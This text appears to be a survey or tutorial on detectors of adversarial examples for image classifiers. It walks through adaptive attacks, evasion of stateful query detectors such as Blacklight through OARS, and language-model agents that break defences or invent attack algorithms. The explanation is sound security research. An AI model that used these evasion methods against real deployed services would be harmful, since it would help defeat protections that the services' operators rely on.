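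An attacker can optimise against the detector as well as the classifier, even if the detector uses a signal with a real connection to the attack. Detectors that were themselves neural networks were the least effective of the ten, which is unsurprising because they share the weakness they are supposed to guard against. Making a detector hard to differentiate does not help much. The steganalysis detector sorts pixel differences into whole-number bins, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on its score and the gradient is zero. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the bins with a smooth approximation and used its gradients to attack the original detector.

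The remaining cause is weak testing. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr's team examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had been tested this way, and got past every one without needing new techniques. Many of the original researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that didn't match the attack's goal well, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed. Roth's attack, which pushed for maximum confidence, had this flaw.

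### Failed attacks and secure detectors

A failed attack is little evidence that a detector is secure, even though a successful one can prove it insecure. The dropout detector caught 60% of adaptive examples until two researchers rewrote their attack's loss function, after which the unchanged detector caught almost none.

A few checks can expose a broken attack. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that in one defence's original evaluation, attacks on MNIST images with an L∞ budget of 0.5 had failed to bring the classifier's accuracy to zero. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, which removes all information about the digit. If the classifier still does well, the attack must be at fault. Passing such a check rules out only the worst mistakes.

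In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues also wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. AI agents have since begun to do that analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents the code of 51 real defences for image classifiers to break, a mixture of detectors and other types. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack was less than half of its accuracy on clean images. In March 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 (21%). An agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of a separate set of 24 defences whose code had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the real ones.

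The 40 defences that survived the best agent were not necessarily secure. For 20 of them, the agent never got the code running in the form it needed, and it failed to get usable gradients from another nine. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Human researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences in the benchmark. The successes are also uncertain, because Carlini and colleagues say they may have run some defences with poor settings.

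These results are now out of date. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Agents have also begun inventing attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help produced algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models, although the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. Defences for images have not caught up, and Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, still describe the robustness of vision systems as largely unsolved.

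## Detectors built for an attacker who knows them

Most of the detectors described so far failed against attackers their designers had not planned for. A few groups instead assumed from the start that the attacker knows everything about the detector. Athalye and colleagues would judge such a defence against any attack, present or future, that stays within the limits its designers stated.

### Two tests that pull in opposite directions

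Noise and dropout tests catch shallow adversarial examples but tend to miss deep ones, so a natural remedy is to add a second test for depth. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, did this using two facts about clean images. Random noise seldom changes a clean image's label, yet an attacker can change it with a tiny, well-chosen perturbation. A clean image therefore lies close to a decision boundary, but in a direction that random noise almost never finds. They expected most altered images to lack one of these properties. (This is the two-test detector that Li and colleagues included in their comparison.)

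The noise test adds Gaussian noise η to the image x and measures how much the class probabilities h change:

Δ = ‖ h(x) − h(x + η) ‖₁

The detector rejects the image if Δ is large. For the boundary test, the detector runs its own attack on the incoming image and counts the gradient steps until the label changes. It does this once with a chosen target class and once accepting any other class, and it rejects the image if either count is too high. A clean image usually changes label after a few steps, while an image deep inside the wrong class takes longer.

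A shallow adversarial example passes the boundary test but fails the noise test. To pass the noise test, the attacker has to push the image deeper, but then it fails the boundary test because it takes too many steps to cross back over the boundary. Yu and colleagues saw this on ImageNet when they optimised adversarial images against the noise test. Δ fell into the range of clean images after about 100 optimisation steps, and at almost the same point the boundary test began to separate the adversarial images from the clean ones.

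They then attacked both tests at once by minimising

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ pushes the image toward its target label, and L₂ keeps Δ small. L₃ rewards images that are one gradient step away from other classes, and L₄ rewards images that are one step away from losing the target label. The L∞ budget was 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, which often left visible marks. The table shows the share of adversarial ImageNet images detected at a 20% false-positive rate, using the PGD version of the loss. The boundary column is for the version with a chosen target class.

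| Attack's learning rate | Noise test alone | Boundary test alone | All tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59% | 21% | 49% |
| 0.03 | 13% | 65% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 72% | 61% |

The attack could evade either test only by performing poorly against the other. Combining the tests sometimes catches less than the better test alone, because the combination uses looser thresholds for each test. Feature squeezing caught almost nothing under a similar attack.

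Even on these numbers, the detector was not secure, because it wrongly rejected one clean image in five and missed half of the attacks in the worst case. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the worst-case detection rate fell to 26% on ImageNet and 19% on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues advised against using the detector on datasets like CIFAR-10, where their network tolerated only a tenth as much noise and the images were relatively far from the boundary. Checking one clean image also took about five seconds. They presented the detector as a significant hurdle for attackers and did not claim it would stop them all.

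### Finding a depth that passes both tests

The two tests conflict less than they seem to. Most clean images pass both, so some range of depths must satisfy both. The flat-boundary approximation suggests this range is wide. With the noise level of σ = 0.1 that Yu and colleagues used on ImageNet, an image at an L2 distance of 0.5 from a flat boundary is five standard deviations away, so noise almost never carries it across. But 0.5 is a very short distance for an attack. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, it changes each colour value by a third of a brightness level. If the attacker can find an adversarial example at that depth, it should pass both tests.

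Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the four-part loss could find it, because balancing even two terms is often hard and they suspected that L₁ dominated the rest. An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this. Removing L₃ and L₄, the terms meant to evade the boundary test, raised the worst-case detection rate at a 10% false-positive rate only from 26% to 30%, so those terms had contributed little to the attack.

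The code also used the raw gradient in L∞ PGD, where the standard version uses only its sign. The raw gradient's length can be close to 1 near the boundary and below 0.00001 when the network is confident, so an attack that follows it barely moves a confidently classified image. The boundary test used the same kind of step, so its count depended heavily on confidence as well as distance. The designers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had chosen the raw gradient on purpose, but Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with the sign.

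Their own attack does not combine the losses at all. It runs 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a deep adversarial example x′, then searches the straight line between x′ and the original image x:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

At α = 0 this is the original image, and at α = 1 it is the deep example. A binary search looks for a value in between that passes both tests. If the image passes the noise test but fails the boundary test, it is too deep and α should go down. If it fails the noise test but passes the boundary test, α should go up. If it fails both, the attack starts again from a new deep example. (The paper prints the two updates the other way round, which would move the image away from the range it needs.)

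For the two-pixel classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, this can take only three steps. The original image (0.2, 0.1) has f = −1, so its own class leads by 1. Suppose PGD produces (0.8, 0.9), where the wrong class leads by 4, and the two tests together accept any lead between 0.7 and 1.3. At α = 0.5 the wrong class's lead is 1.5, which is too large, and at α = 0.25 it is 0.25, which is too small. At α = 0.375 it is 0.875, so the image passes both tests.

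Real networks have curved boundaries, so the line is not guaranteed to cross a suitable region, but in practice it nearly always did. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues used the original budget of 0.1, so the result does not show how the detector would perform against near-optimal perturbations. Yu and colleagues had tried a budget of 0.03 with their weaker attack, and the worst-case detection rate on ImageNet was 57% at a 20% false positive rate.

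### When extra distortion counts as security

Another way to resist an informed attacker is to make evasion require a larger perturbation. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, kept Feinman's density detector but changed how the classifier learns. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the true class a high probability and does not care how it divides the rest. Pang and colleagues trained a ten-class network to do the opposite, to give the true class a probability of zero and each of the nine others a probability of 1/9:

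loss = −(1/9) · Σ over i≠y of log F(x)ᵢ

Here F(x)ᵢ is the probability of class i, and y is the true class. After training, they flipped the sign of every logit. If the first of three classes is the true one, logits of (−6, 2, 2) become (6, −2, −2), so the true class has the highest logit and the two wrong classes have equal logits.

In the last hidden layer, the points where all the wrong classes tie form a thin region, and this training gathers the clean images of a class close to it. The density detector can therefore accept a much smaller region, so an attacker who wants the label "dog" has to land in the thin region for dogs instead of just crossing the boundary. The new training had almost no effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer network had an error rate of 7.0% with it and 7.1% without it.

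Pang and colleagues tested the detector with Carlini and Wagner's density attack, which is designed to give the altered image a higher density than half of the training images. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per number, in brightness levels. The last column gives the L2 distance used elsewhere, which is this value multiplied by √n/255 for an image with n numbers.

| Dataset and training | Attacks that missed the density target | Average distortion, levels | Average L2 distance |
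|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1% | 17.1 | 1.88 |
| MNIST, reversed | 77% | 31.6 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, reversed | 12% | 3.9 | 0.85 |

On CIFAR-10, the training tripled the distance, but 88% of the attacks still reached the density target. Pang and colleagues argued that these images have visible noise and that people could easily filter them out. That is doubtful because the average change was only four brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner needed a larger average distance, 1.1, to evade the dropout detector on CIFAR-10, and they judged those changes invisible. Both groups judged by eye, on different images. Visible noise also helps only if a person looks at the image, and people often use automatic classifiers to avoid doing that.

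A detector that forces attackers to use more distortion is secure against a fixed budget only if the smallest perturbation that evades it is larger than the budget for nearly every image. The average distortion doesn't show whether this is true. If half of the images need 0.3 and the other half need 1.4, the average is 0.85, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 succeeds on half of them. The distortion an attack uses is also only an upper limit on what is needed, since a better attack might find a smaller perturbation.

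With those caveats, the CIFAR-10 result could matter for an L2 budget of about 0.5, which lies between the two averages. It offers little protection against the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74.

The MNIST result may be weaker than it looks, because the density target that 77% of the attacks missed was the median density of the training images. A detector that rejects only 5% of clean images has a much lower threshold, so some of those attacks could still have passed.

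Pang and colleagues also tried to fool a confidence test and the density test together, by requiring the wrong class to lead by 5 logits. They concluded that the two tests are hard to fool at once, because none of the resulting images reached the density target. However, the attack also failed completely on the networks with ordinary training, so the new training cannot explain the failure. Clean images routinely have both high confidence and high density, so it is at least as likely that the search balanced the two goals badly.

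### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used to make classifiers more robust, also works on detectors. The defender attacks the current detector, trains it on the resulting examples, and repeats. Hosseini and colleagues had no success with a small detector trained this way on logits, but larger detectors that take the whole image as input have done better.

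In 2020 Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The "dog" detector learned to accept images of dogs and reject images of other things, even when an attacker had perturbed them to fool it. In one version, an ordinary classifier assigns the label and the detector for that label checks it. In the other, the system uses the label of the highest-scoring detector and rejects the image if that score is too low.

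Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to survive. It was simple, and its designers had tested it with a sensible adaptive attack. But they found a flaw in that attack's loss function. Once the classifier had been fooled, the attack was set up to raise the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. It could therefore work on raising the "truck" detector's score while the classifier's output was "dog", although only the "dog" detector mattered.

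Tramèr and colleagues attacked each of the nine wrong classes in turn and kept the best result. At a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a separate classifier, and from 55% to 37% for the version without one. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered robust accuracy by only one more point, and they thought a better attack was unlikely to lower it much further. The 37% is some of the better evidence that a detector can give partial security, although an adversarially trained classifier with no detector did better.

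Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) reported much higher numbers in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. Their method, RADAR, starts with a network trained to recognise PGD examples from the pixels. It then uses the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues to attack the classifier and the detector simultaneously. RADAR trains the detector on an even mix of clean and attacked images and leaves the classifier unchanged.

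Before this training, all six detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on ordinary PGD, and most had an AUC of 0.00 on the orthogonal attack. Afterward, every AUC was at least 0.94. At a 5% false-positive rate, the orthogonal attack's average success rate fell from 84% to 1% on CIFAR-10 and from 98% to 0% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual size.

Lapid and colleagues also report a robust accuracy of 99.8% at 8/255 with 5% false positives. The 99.8% is probably the share of attacks that failed. It cannot be robust accuracy with detection, because the false positives alone would limit that to 95%, and the classifiers' accuracy of 92% to 94% on CIFAR-10 lowers the limit further.

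A more serious problem is that their attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew. A good attack should never do worse with a larger budget, because every perturbation within a smaller budget is also within the larger one. At some smaller budgets, the attacks succeeded up to 17% of the time against at least one detector. The true rate against that detector at 16/255 must be at least as high, but the highest rate they measured there was 6%, so the attacks missed adversarial examples that had already been found at smaller budgets.

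The attack's loss also stopped falling after a few steps, at a level far higher than before the training. Lapid and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of resilience. But a network whose gradients don't guide the attack would produce the same curve, and adversarial examples could still exist near each image. The main attacks used steps of 0.03, about half the budget, so the search was coarse. They were all L∞ attacks from the PGD family, so near-optimal L2 perturbations remained untested.

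Two of the three researchers later worked on a detector trained without adversarial images. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) attaches small networks, called U-CAN, to several layers of a frozen classifier. They are trained on clean images to pull each class into a tight cluster and push the clusters apart, so that a small shift in the features is easier to detect. A standard detector then uses the refined features.

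They scored U-CAN by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial) and recall (the true-positive rate). Its best version averaged 90.1% against attackers who did not know about it and 70.0% against an adaptive attack. If half of the inputs are adversarial, a detector that flags everything does nearly as well as that second figure, with a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. In four of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, U-CAN scored between 66.4% and 66.6% under the adaptive attack. An older nearest-neighbour detector did slightly better under the same attack, averaging 71.2%.

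### A verifier that learns the true label

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) returned to adversarial training and obtained more modest but more believable results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the original classifier fixed and train a copy, the verifier, to check its labels. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.15, the suspicion score is 0.85. The system rejects the image if the score is above the threshold for that class, which is set so that about 5% of clean images are rejected.

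During training, an attack with a budget of 8/255 tries to alter each image so that the classifier gives it a particular wrong label, the verifier's confidence in the true label falls, and the classifier's internal activations resemble those of a real member of the wrong class. For the last goal, Vashagh and Razavi-Far use an "activation signature", a set of up to 256 activations that best distinguish real members of a class from adversarial images aimed at it.

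The verifier then trains on both the clean image and the altered one. It is trained to give both the true label, with more weight on the altered image, and to stay close to the original classifier's probabilities on the clean one. It is therefore an adversarially trained classifier used as a detector. It detects an attack when it predicts the image's true label and the original classifier predicts a different one.

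They tested the verifier with attacks that targeted both networks, and tested four older kinds of score the same way. The table shows bypass rates on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | Bypass rate |
|---|---|
| Verifier | 57% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98% |
| Energy, computed from all the logits | 99% |
| Highest class probability | 99% |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | 100% |

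Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the difference. In a separate ablation, removing it raised the verifier's bypass rate from 54% to 99.8%. Removing the signatures lowered the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 by six points, to 51%, but made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

Two attacks that the verifier had not seen in training, APGD and a refined version of AutoAttack, had bypass rates within half a point of PGD's, so one badly tuned attack is less likely to explain the result. But all three take gradient steps within the same L∞ budget, so they are a narrow sample of possible attacks.

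A bypass rate of 57% leaves the whole system with limited security. The classifier labels about 93% of clean images correctly, and the attacks fooled it at least 96% of the time. Multiplying these three rates shows that at least 51 of every 100 images end up with a wrong label that the verifier accepts, so robust accuracy with detection can be at most about 42%. Tramèr and colleagues put the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network of the same design, ResNet-18, at more than 40% with no detector. The comparison is rough because the two systems had different training data.

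The real figure is probably lower than 42%, because the attack targeted only one preassigned wrong class per image. A real attacker can try all nine wrong classes and keep whichever works. When Tramèr and colleagues did this and corrected the loss function, Yin's detectors lost much of their apparent robustness.

### Comparing the L∞ and L2 budgets

The verifier did far worse on CIFAR-10 when Vashagh and Razavi-Far switched to a Carlini-Wagner-style L2 attack, which bypassed it 96% of the time. They describe this as a limitation across perturbation types. But the L2 attack also had a larger budget, so the type of perturbation may not be the main reason the verifier did worse.

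On a 32 × 32 colour image, the L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74, while the limit for the L2 attack was 3.0. Every perturbation allowed in the L∞ test was therefore also allowed in the L2 test, along with many larger ones. A perfect attacker would do at least as well under the L2 limit as under the L∞ limit, whichever perturbations the verifier was trained on.

The limit is also so large that the result is hard to apply to near-optimal perturbations. An L2 distance of 3.0 is nearly 18 times the average that Carlini and Wagner needed on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Spread evenly, it changes each color value by about 14 brightness levels. The verifier may have failed because the perturbations were large, because L2 attacks distribute their changes differently, or for both reasons. Repeating the attack with several L2 limits between 0.2 and 3.0 would help separate these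 explanations.

The 57% counts as a break under the standard of Athalye and colleagues, but the 96% does not, because the defence promises security only within an L∞ budget of 8/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest training on several norms at once as a next step, though this may weaken the protection against L∞ attacks somewhat.

Results on the other two datasets fit the idea that image size matters. SVHN images are also 32 × 32, while STL-10 photographs are 96 × 96.

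| Dataset | Bypass, L∞ limit of 8/255 | Bypass, L2 limit of 3.0 | Largest L2 distance within the L∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 1.74 |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% | 1.74 |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% | 5.22 at full size |

A 96 × 96 colour image has nine times as many numbers as a 32 × 32 one, so the same L∞ limit allows an L2 distance three times as large. For changes spread evenly over the whole image, the L2 limit of 3.0 allows fewer than five brightness levels per number, which makes it the tighter of the two limits. That could explain why the L2 attack did worse than the L∞ attack on STL-10 but much better on the other datasets.

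This explanation is an inference, because *Learning to Verify* does not give the input size for STL-10. In *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper about moving detectors between classifiers, the same two researchers shrank the STL-10 images to 32 × 32. The verifier took about four times as long per image on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that they did not shrink the images for it. If they did, the 38% must understate the danger, because the L2 attacker could have reused the L∞ perturbations and bypassed the verifier at least 51% of the time.

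## Attackers who see only part of the system

Commercial image services usually keep their classifiers and detectors on their own servers, so an attacker cannot compute the models' gradients. A detector that fails against an attacker with perfect knowledge might still be secure in that setting, depending on how much the attacker can learn from other models or from the service's answers.

### Attacking a substitute

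Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained for the same task, so an attacker who can't see the real system can build the attack using a substitute and try it on the real one.

Carlini and Wagner attacked Grosse's detector, which adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier. They split the MNIST training set in half and trained a protected network on each half. The attacker had full access to one network and none to the other. The attack succeeded on the hidden network 98% of the time, at an average L2 distance of 5.3. With two unprotected networks, the success rate was also 98%, at a distance of 5.1.

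For an attacker with full access, the distances were 2.26 with the detector and 2.05 without it. Secrecy therefore more than doubled the size of the perturbations, but nearly all of the increase came from hiding the classifier, and the detector added only 4%.

To test Metzen's side network, Carlini and Wagner let the attacker see the classifier but not the detector. On MNIST, low-confidence adversarial examples transferred from one detector to another 84% of the time, and high-confidence ones 98% of the time, with 28% more distortion. Hiding the density detector helped even less, because an attacker with 5% of the training data could evade a detector built from the other 95% without any extra distortion.

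The dropout detector was a partial exception, but only because an attack on it already has to work for many randomly thinned networks. The resulting adversarial examples therefore transfer well. On MNIST, 90% of them fooled a second model, and raising their average distance from 3.68 to 4.23 increased this to 98%.

On CIFAR-10, transferable examples needed about four times as much distortion as ordinary ones, which would raise the average from 0.17 to about 0.7. This is less than the 1.1 that Carlini and Wagner judged invisible. However, their attacker knew the type of defence and had similar training data. An attacker who had to guess both would probably do worse.

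### Why secrecy favours noisy perturbations

Networks trained on different data have slightly different decision boundaries, so an attacker who stops just past the substitute's boundary may not have crossed the real one. Suppose the substitute is the two-pixel classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and the real classifier is g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5. For the image (0.2, 0.1), the shortest attack on the substitute has length 0.2, but it fails on the real classifier because it raises g only to −0.5. An attack of length 0.4 raises f to 1 and g to 0.5, so it succeeds. With access to g, the attacker could have stopped just past 0.3.

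Hiding the system therefore pushes attackers from near-optimal perturbations towards noisier ones that go deeper into the wrong class. This makes the noise and dropout tests less effective, because they work best on examples just past the decision boundary, which these attackers have good reason to avoid.

Secrecy can still help if the perturbation budget is tight. On MNIST, an L2 budget of 3 would allow the average informed attack on Grosse's detector but not the average transferred attack. But secrecy would help the unprotected network almost as much, so this is not evidence for the detector.

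### Finding the boundary with queries

An attacker can also learn from the real system's outputs without using a substitute model. Some services return a probability for each class, while others return only the label.

NES, an attack that uses the probabilities, estimates the gradient by adding small random changes to the image:

gradient ≈ (1/(σn)) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random direction, σ is the size of the change, and L is the loss computed from the service's answer. Directions that raise the loss more get more weight, so the average points roughly towards higher loss. The attack then takes a PGD step and repeats. The Boundary attack needs only labels. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, while checking that the label stays wrong.

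These attacks used to need many queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), the Boundary attack needed an average of 14,720 queries per CIFAR-10 image, and a label-only version of NES needed 325,200. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked four commercial services, including Google's and Baidu's, with an L∞ budget of 0.05. One version of the attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, with an average of about 20 queries per success. Part of the improvement comes from an easier goal, since the 2026 attack could produce any wrong label, while the 2019 attacks had to produce a particular one.

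### Looking for runs of similar queries

Query attacks send many near-copies of the same image, so Chen and colleagues proposed a stateful detector, which stores earlier queries and checks for similar ones instead of looking for traces of an attack in a single image. The detector encodes each image with a network trained to give similar images similar codes, then measures the average distance between a new image and its 50 nearest neighbours among the account's earlier queries. If the distance is too small, the service bans the account.

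The detector raised an average of 288 alarms during a Boundary attack and 6,377 during an NES attack, so the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts. But it cannot raise an alarm until an account has sent about 50 queries, and newer attacks need far fewer accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) evaded it with the Square attack in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, using an average of 67 queries and two accounts.

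Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, removed the dependence on accounts by comparing each query with those of all users. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight works as follows:

1. It rounds the image's 3,072 numbers to coarse levels, 50 brightness steps apart.
2. It slides a window of 20 numbers along the image, one number at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It turns each window into a hash, a scrambled number that changes completely if anything in the window changes. A secret random value prevents attackers from predicting the hashes.
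4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint, and rejects the image if more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint.

If a perturbation changes a tenth of the windows, about 45 of the 50 hashes should still match. To avoid rejection, an attacker has to change roughly half the windows between any two queries.

Blacklight detected all five attacks its designers tried, after an average of 2 to 28 queries on CIFAR-10. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

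The designers also simulated an attacker who could obtain an exact gradient with each query. Blacklight detected all of the simulated Carlini-Wagner attacks and 81% of the PGD attacks, which took an average of 6.3 and 3.1 queries respectively. Detection of the Boundary attack and of HSJA, a faster relative, fell further, from 100% at a perturbation budget of 0.1 to 40% at 0.2. Both attacks start far from the original image and move toward it, so a larger budget probably lets them stop before their queries become very similar.

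### Using rejections as a guide

Feng and colleagues realised that an attacker can learn from Blacklight's rejections. Their method, OARS, modifies existing query attacks in two ways. Before the attack, it uses binary search to find the smallest amount of query noise that the detector usually accepts, raising the noise if the detector rejects too many test queries and lowering it otherwise. During the attack, it uses this amount of noise and replaces any rejected query with a new random one.

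Without OARS, every attack in the table had a 0% success rate against Blacklight. NES and Square use probabilities, while SurFree and the last two attacks in the table need only labels. The final adversarial example had to stay within a budget of 0.05, measured in L∞ for NES and Square and in normalised L2 for the others.

| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, average queries | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, average queries |
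|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| HSJA | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

At typical prices, the additional queries cost the attacker at most about $18 per image. A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false-positive rate on small images from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

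Liu and colleagues later evaded Blacklight with far fewer queries by adding random noise to their own attack. The attack succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries each, and Blacklight detected none of the attempts. When they left out the noise, Blacklight detected 76.5% of attempts.

### Adding the classifier's probabilities

Later designs use more information about the sequence of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a detector that examines a graph of the links between queries, and reports better resistance than Blacklight's. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) adds the classifier's probabilities, or soft labels, which the defender can use even if the service shows users only the label.

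Their detector has two phases. The first resembles Blacklight but rounds more coarsely, in steps of 80 instead of 50, and adds randomness to the rounding. It collects similar queries into groups. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second phase takes the class that the classifier gave the first image and follows that class's probability through the group. An attack chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so the probability should drift. The detector checks for this with the Ljung-Box test:

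Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart. The detector raises an alarm if a Q at least this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time. With 15 queries and only k = 1, a correlation of 0.6 raises an alarm (Q = 6.6, with a chance of about 1%), but a correlation of 0.5 does not (Q = 4.6, about 3%).

This second phase greatly reduces false alarms from harmless sequences of similar images, such as frames from a fixed camera. In one test, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 100 camera sequences, while Blacklight flagged nearly all of both.

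The second phase can only cancel alarms, so an adaptive attacker needs to evade only one of the two phases. Lee and colleagues tested OARS against only the first. Neither HSJA nor the Boundary attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weak evidence on CIFAR-10, because their versions of the two attacks also failed every time against ordinary Blacklight, while Feng and colleagues' versions had beaten it 82% and 98% of the time. The ImageNet result is stronger, because the same attacks beat ordinary Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time on that dataset. Nobody tested an attacker who adds decoy queries to hide the drift in the probabilities.

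Another weakness is that the second phase needs at least 15 queries to run. With a fixed setting, Liu's attack took a median of 6 to 10 queries per success on three of the four commercial services, so at least half of those successes would have come before the second phase could run.

### Does the added noise defeat the attack?

Lee and colleagues argue that OARS can evade their detector only by adding so much noise that it "defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack". They write that OARS produces adversarial examples this way, although their experiment recorded no successes. Under the universal threat, noise defeats the attack only if it pushes the final image outside the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues include a limit ε in their threat model but give no value for it, so readers cannot tell whether the noise exceeds it.

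Their figures also describe the noise in the attacker's exploratory queries, which only the service receives, while this argument depends on the noise in the final image. The two can differ a lot. When Feng and colleagues ran NES with OARS on CIFAR-10, the exploratory noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.05, yet the final images stayed within 0.05 of the originals at every pixel. Liu's attack clips its noise so that no query changes any pixel by more than the perturbation size it is testing.

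The final image must also pass the detector, so it must differ enough from every earlier query. A rough calculation suggests that the usual budget allows this. If every number in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8 brightness levels, each has a 16% chance of being rounded to a different value by Blacklight. A window of 20 rounded numbers then stays the same with probability 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. With rounding steps of 80, the probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. More windows would stay the same in real images, because neighbouring pixels have similar values, but coarser rounding alone does not force the attacker to exceed the budget.

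Heavy query noise could also stop an attack by making its gradient estimates useless. That would be a real defence, and it may explain the failures on ImageNet. To show this, Lee and colleagues would need to set a budget and report how often a well-tuned attack finds an accepted image within it.

### Attacks prepared offline

Stateful detectors have no defence against an attacker who develops an adversarial image entirely on a substitute model and submits only the finished image, because there are no earlier queries for it to resemble. If the image fails, the attacker can try an unrelated one. If one in five images transfers, the attacker needs five attempts on average to succeed.

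Chen and colleagues acknowledged this limit and suggested combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made for other networks. The Blacklight paper tested the combination on CIFAR-10, and a substitute-model attack from 2017 never succeeded. A single older attack is a weak test, and the stateful detector contributed nothing to the result. Protection against offline attacks has to come entirely from the classifier or from a detector that examines single images.

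## Proofs about what a detector can achieve

A proof can cover every allowed perturbation, near-optimal or noisy, while an attack tests a detector only at the points the attacker reaches. In the most general result, Tramèr showed how to turn any detector that is secure within a distance ε into a classifier that labels altered images correctly within ε/2. Very robust classifiers have been hard to build, so this is a reason to doubt very strong results for detectors.

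### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a classifier with a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 80% at distance ε. Tramèr's new classifier takes an image x̂, which may be altered, and works as follows:

1. It runs the original system on x̂. If the system accepts the image, the new classifier copies its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the new classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and copies that label.
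3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

The new classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 80% at distance ε/2 and is at least as accurate as the original system on clean images.

To see why, take a clean image x with true label y on which the original system is secure. The system accepts x and labels it y, and it gives the label y to every other image it accepts within ε of x. An attacker now moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The search around x̂ has something to find, because x itself is in range. It may find a different accepted image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

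d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and its label must be y.

In a one-dimensional example, a cat is at 0 and a dog is at 10. The system accepts points from −1 to 1 as cats and points from 9 to 11 as dogs, and rejects everything else. It is secure at ε = 8, because moving the cat by 8 doesn't reach the dog region. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the system rejects it. The new classifier then searches from 0 to 8 and finds only points accepted as cats. If the attacker moves the cat to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and finds both a cat and a dog, so the answer may be wrong. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the cat has moved more than ε/2, which is 4.

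The factor of two is an advantage for detection. The point 5 could be an altered cat or an altered dog, and no classifier can be right in both cases, but a detector can reject the point in either case.

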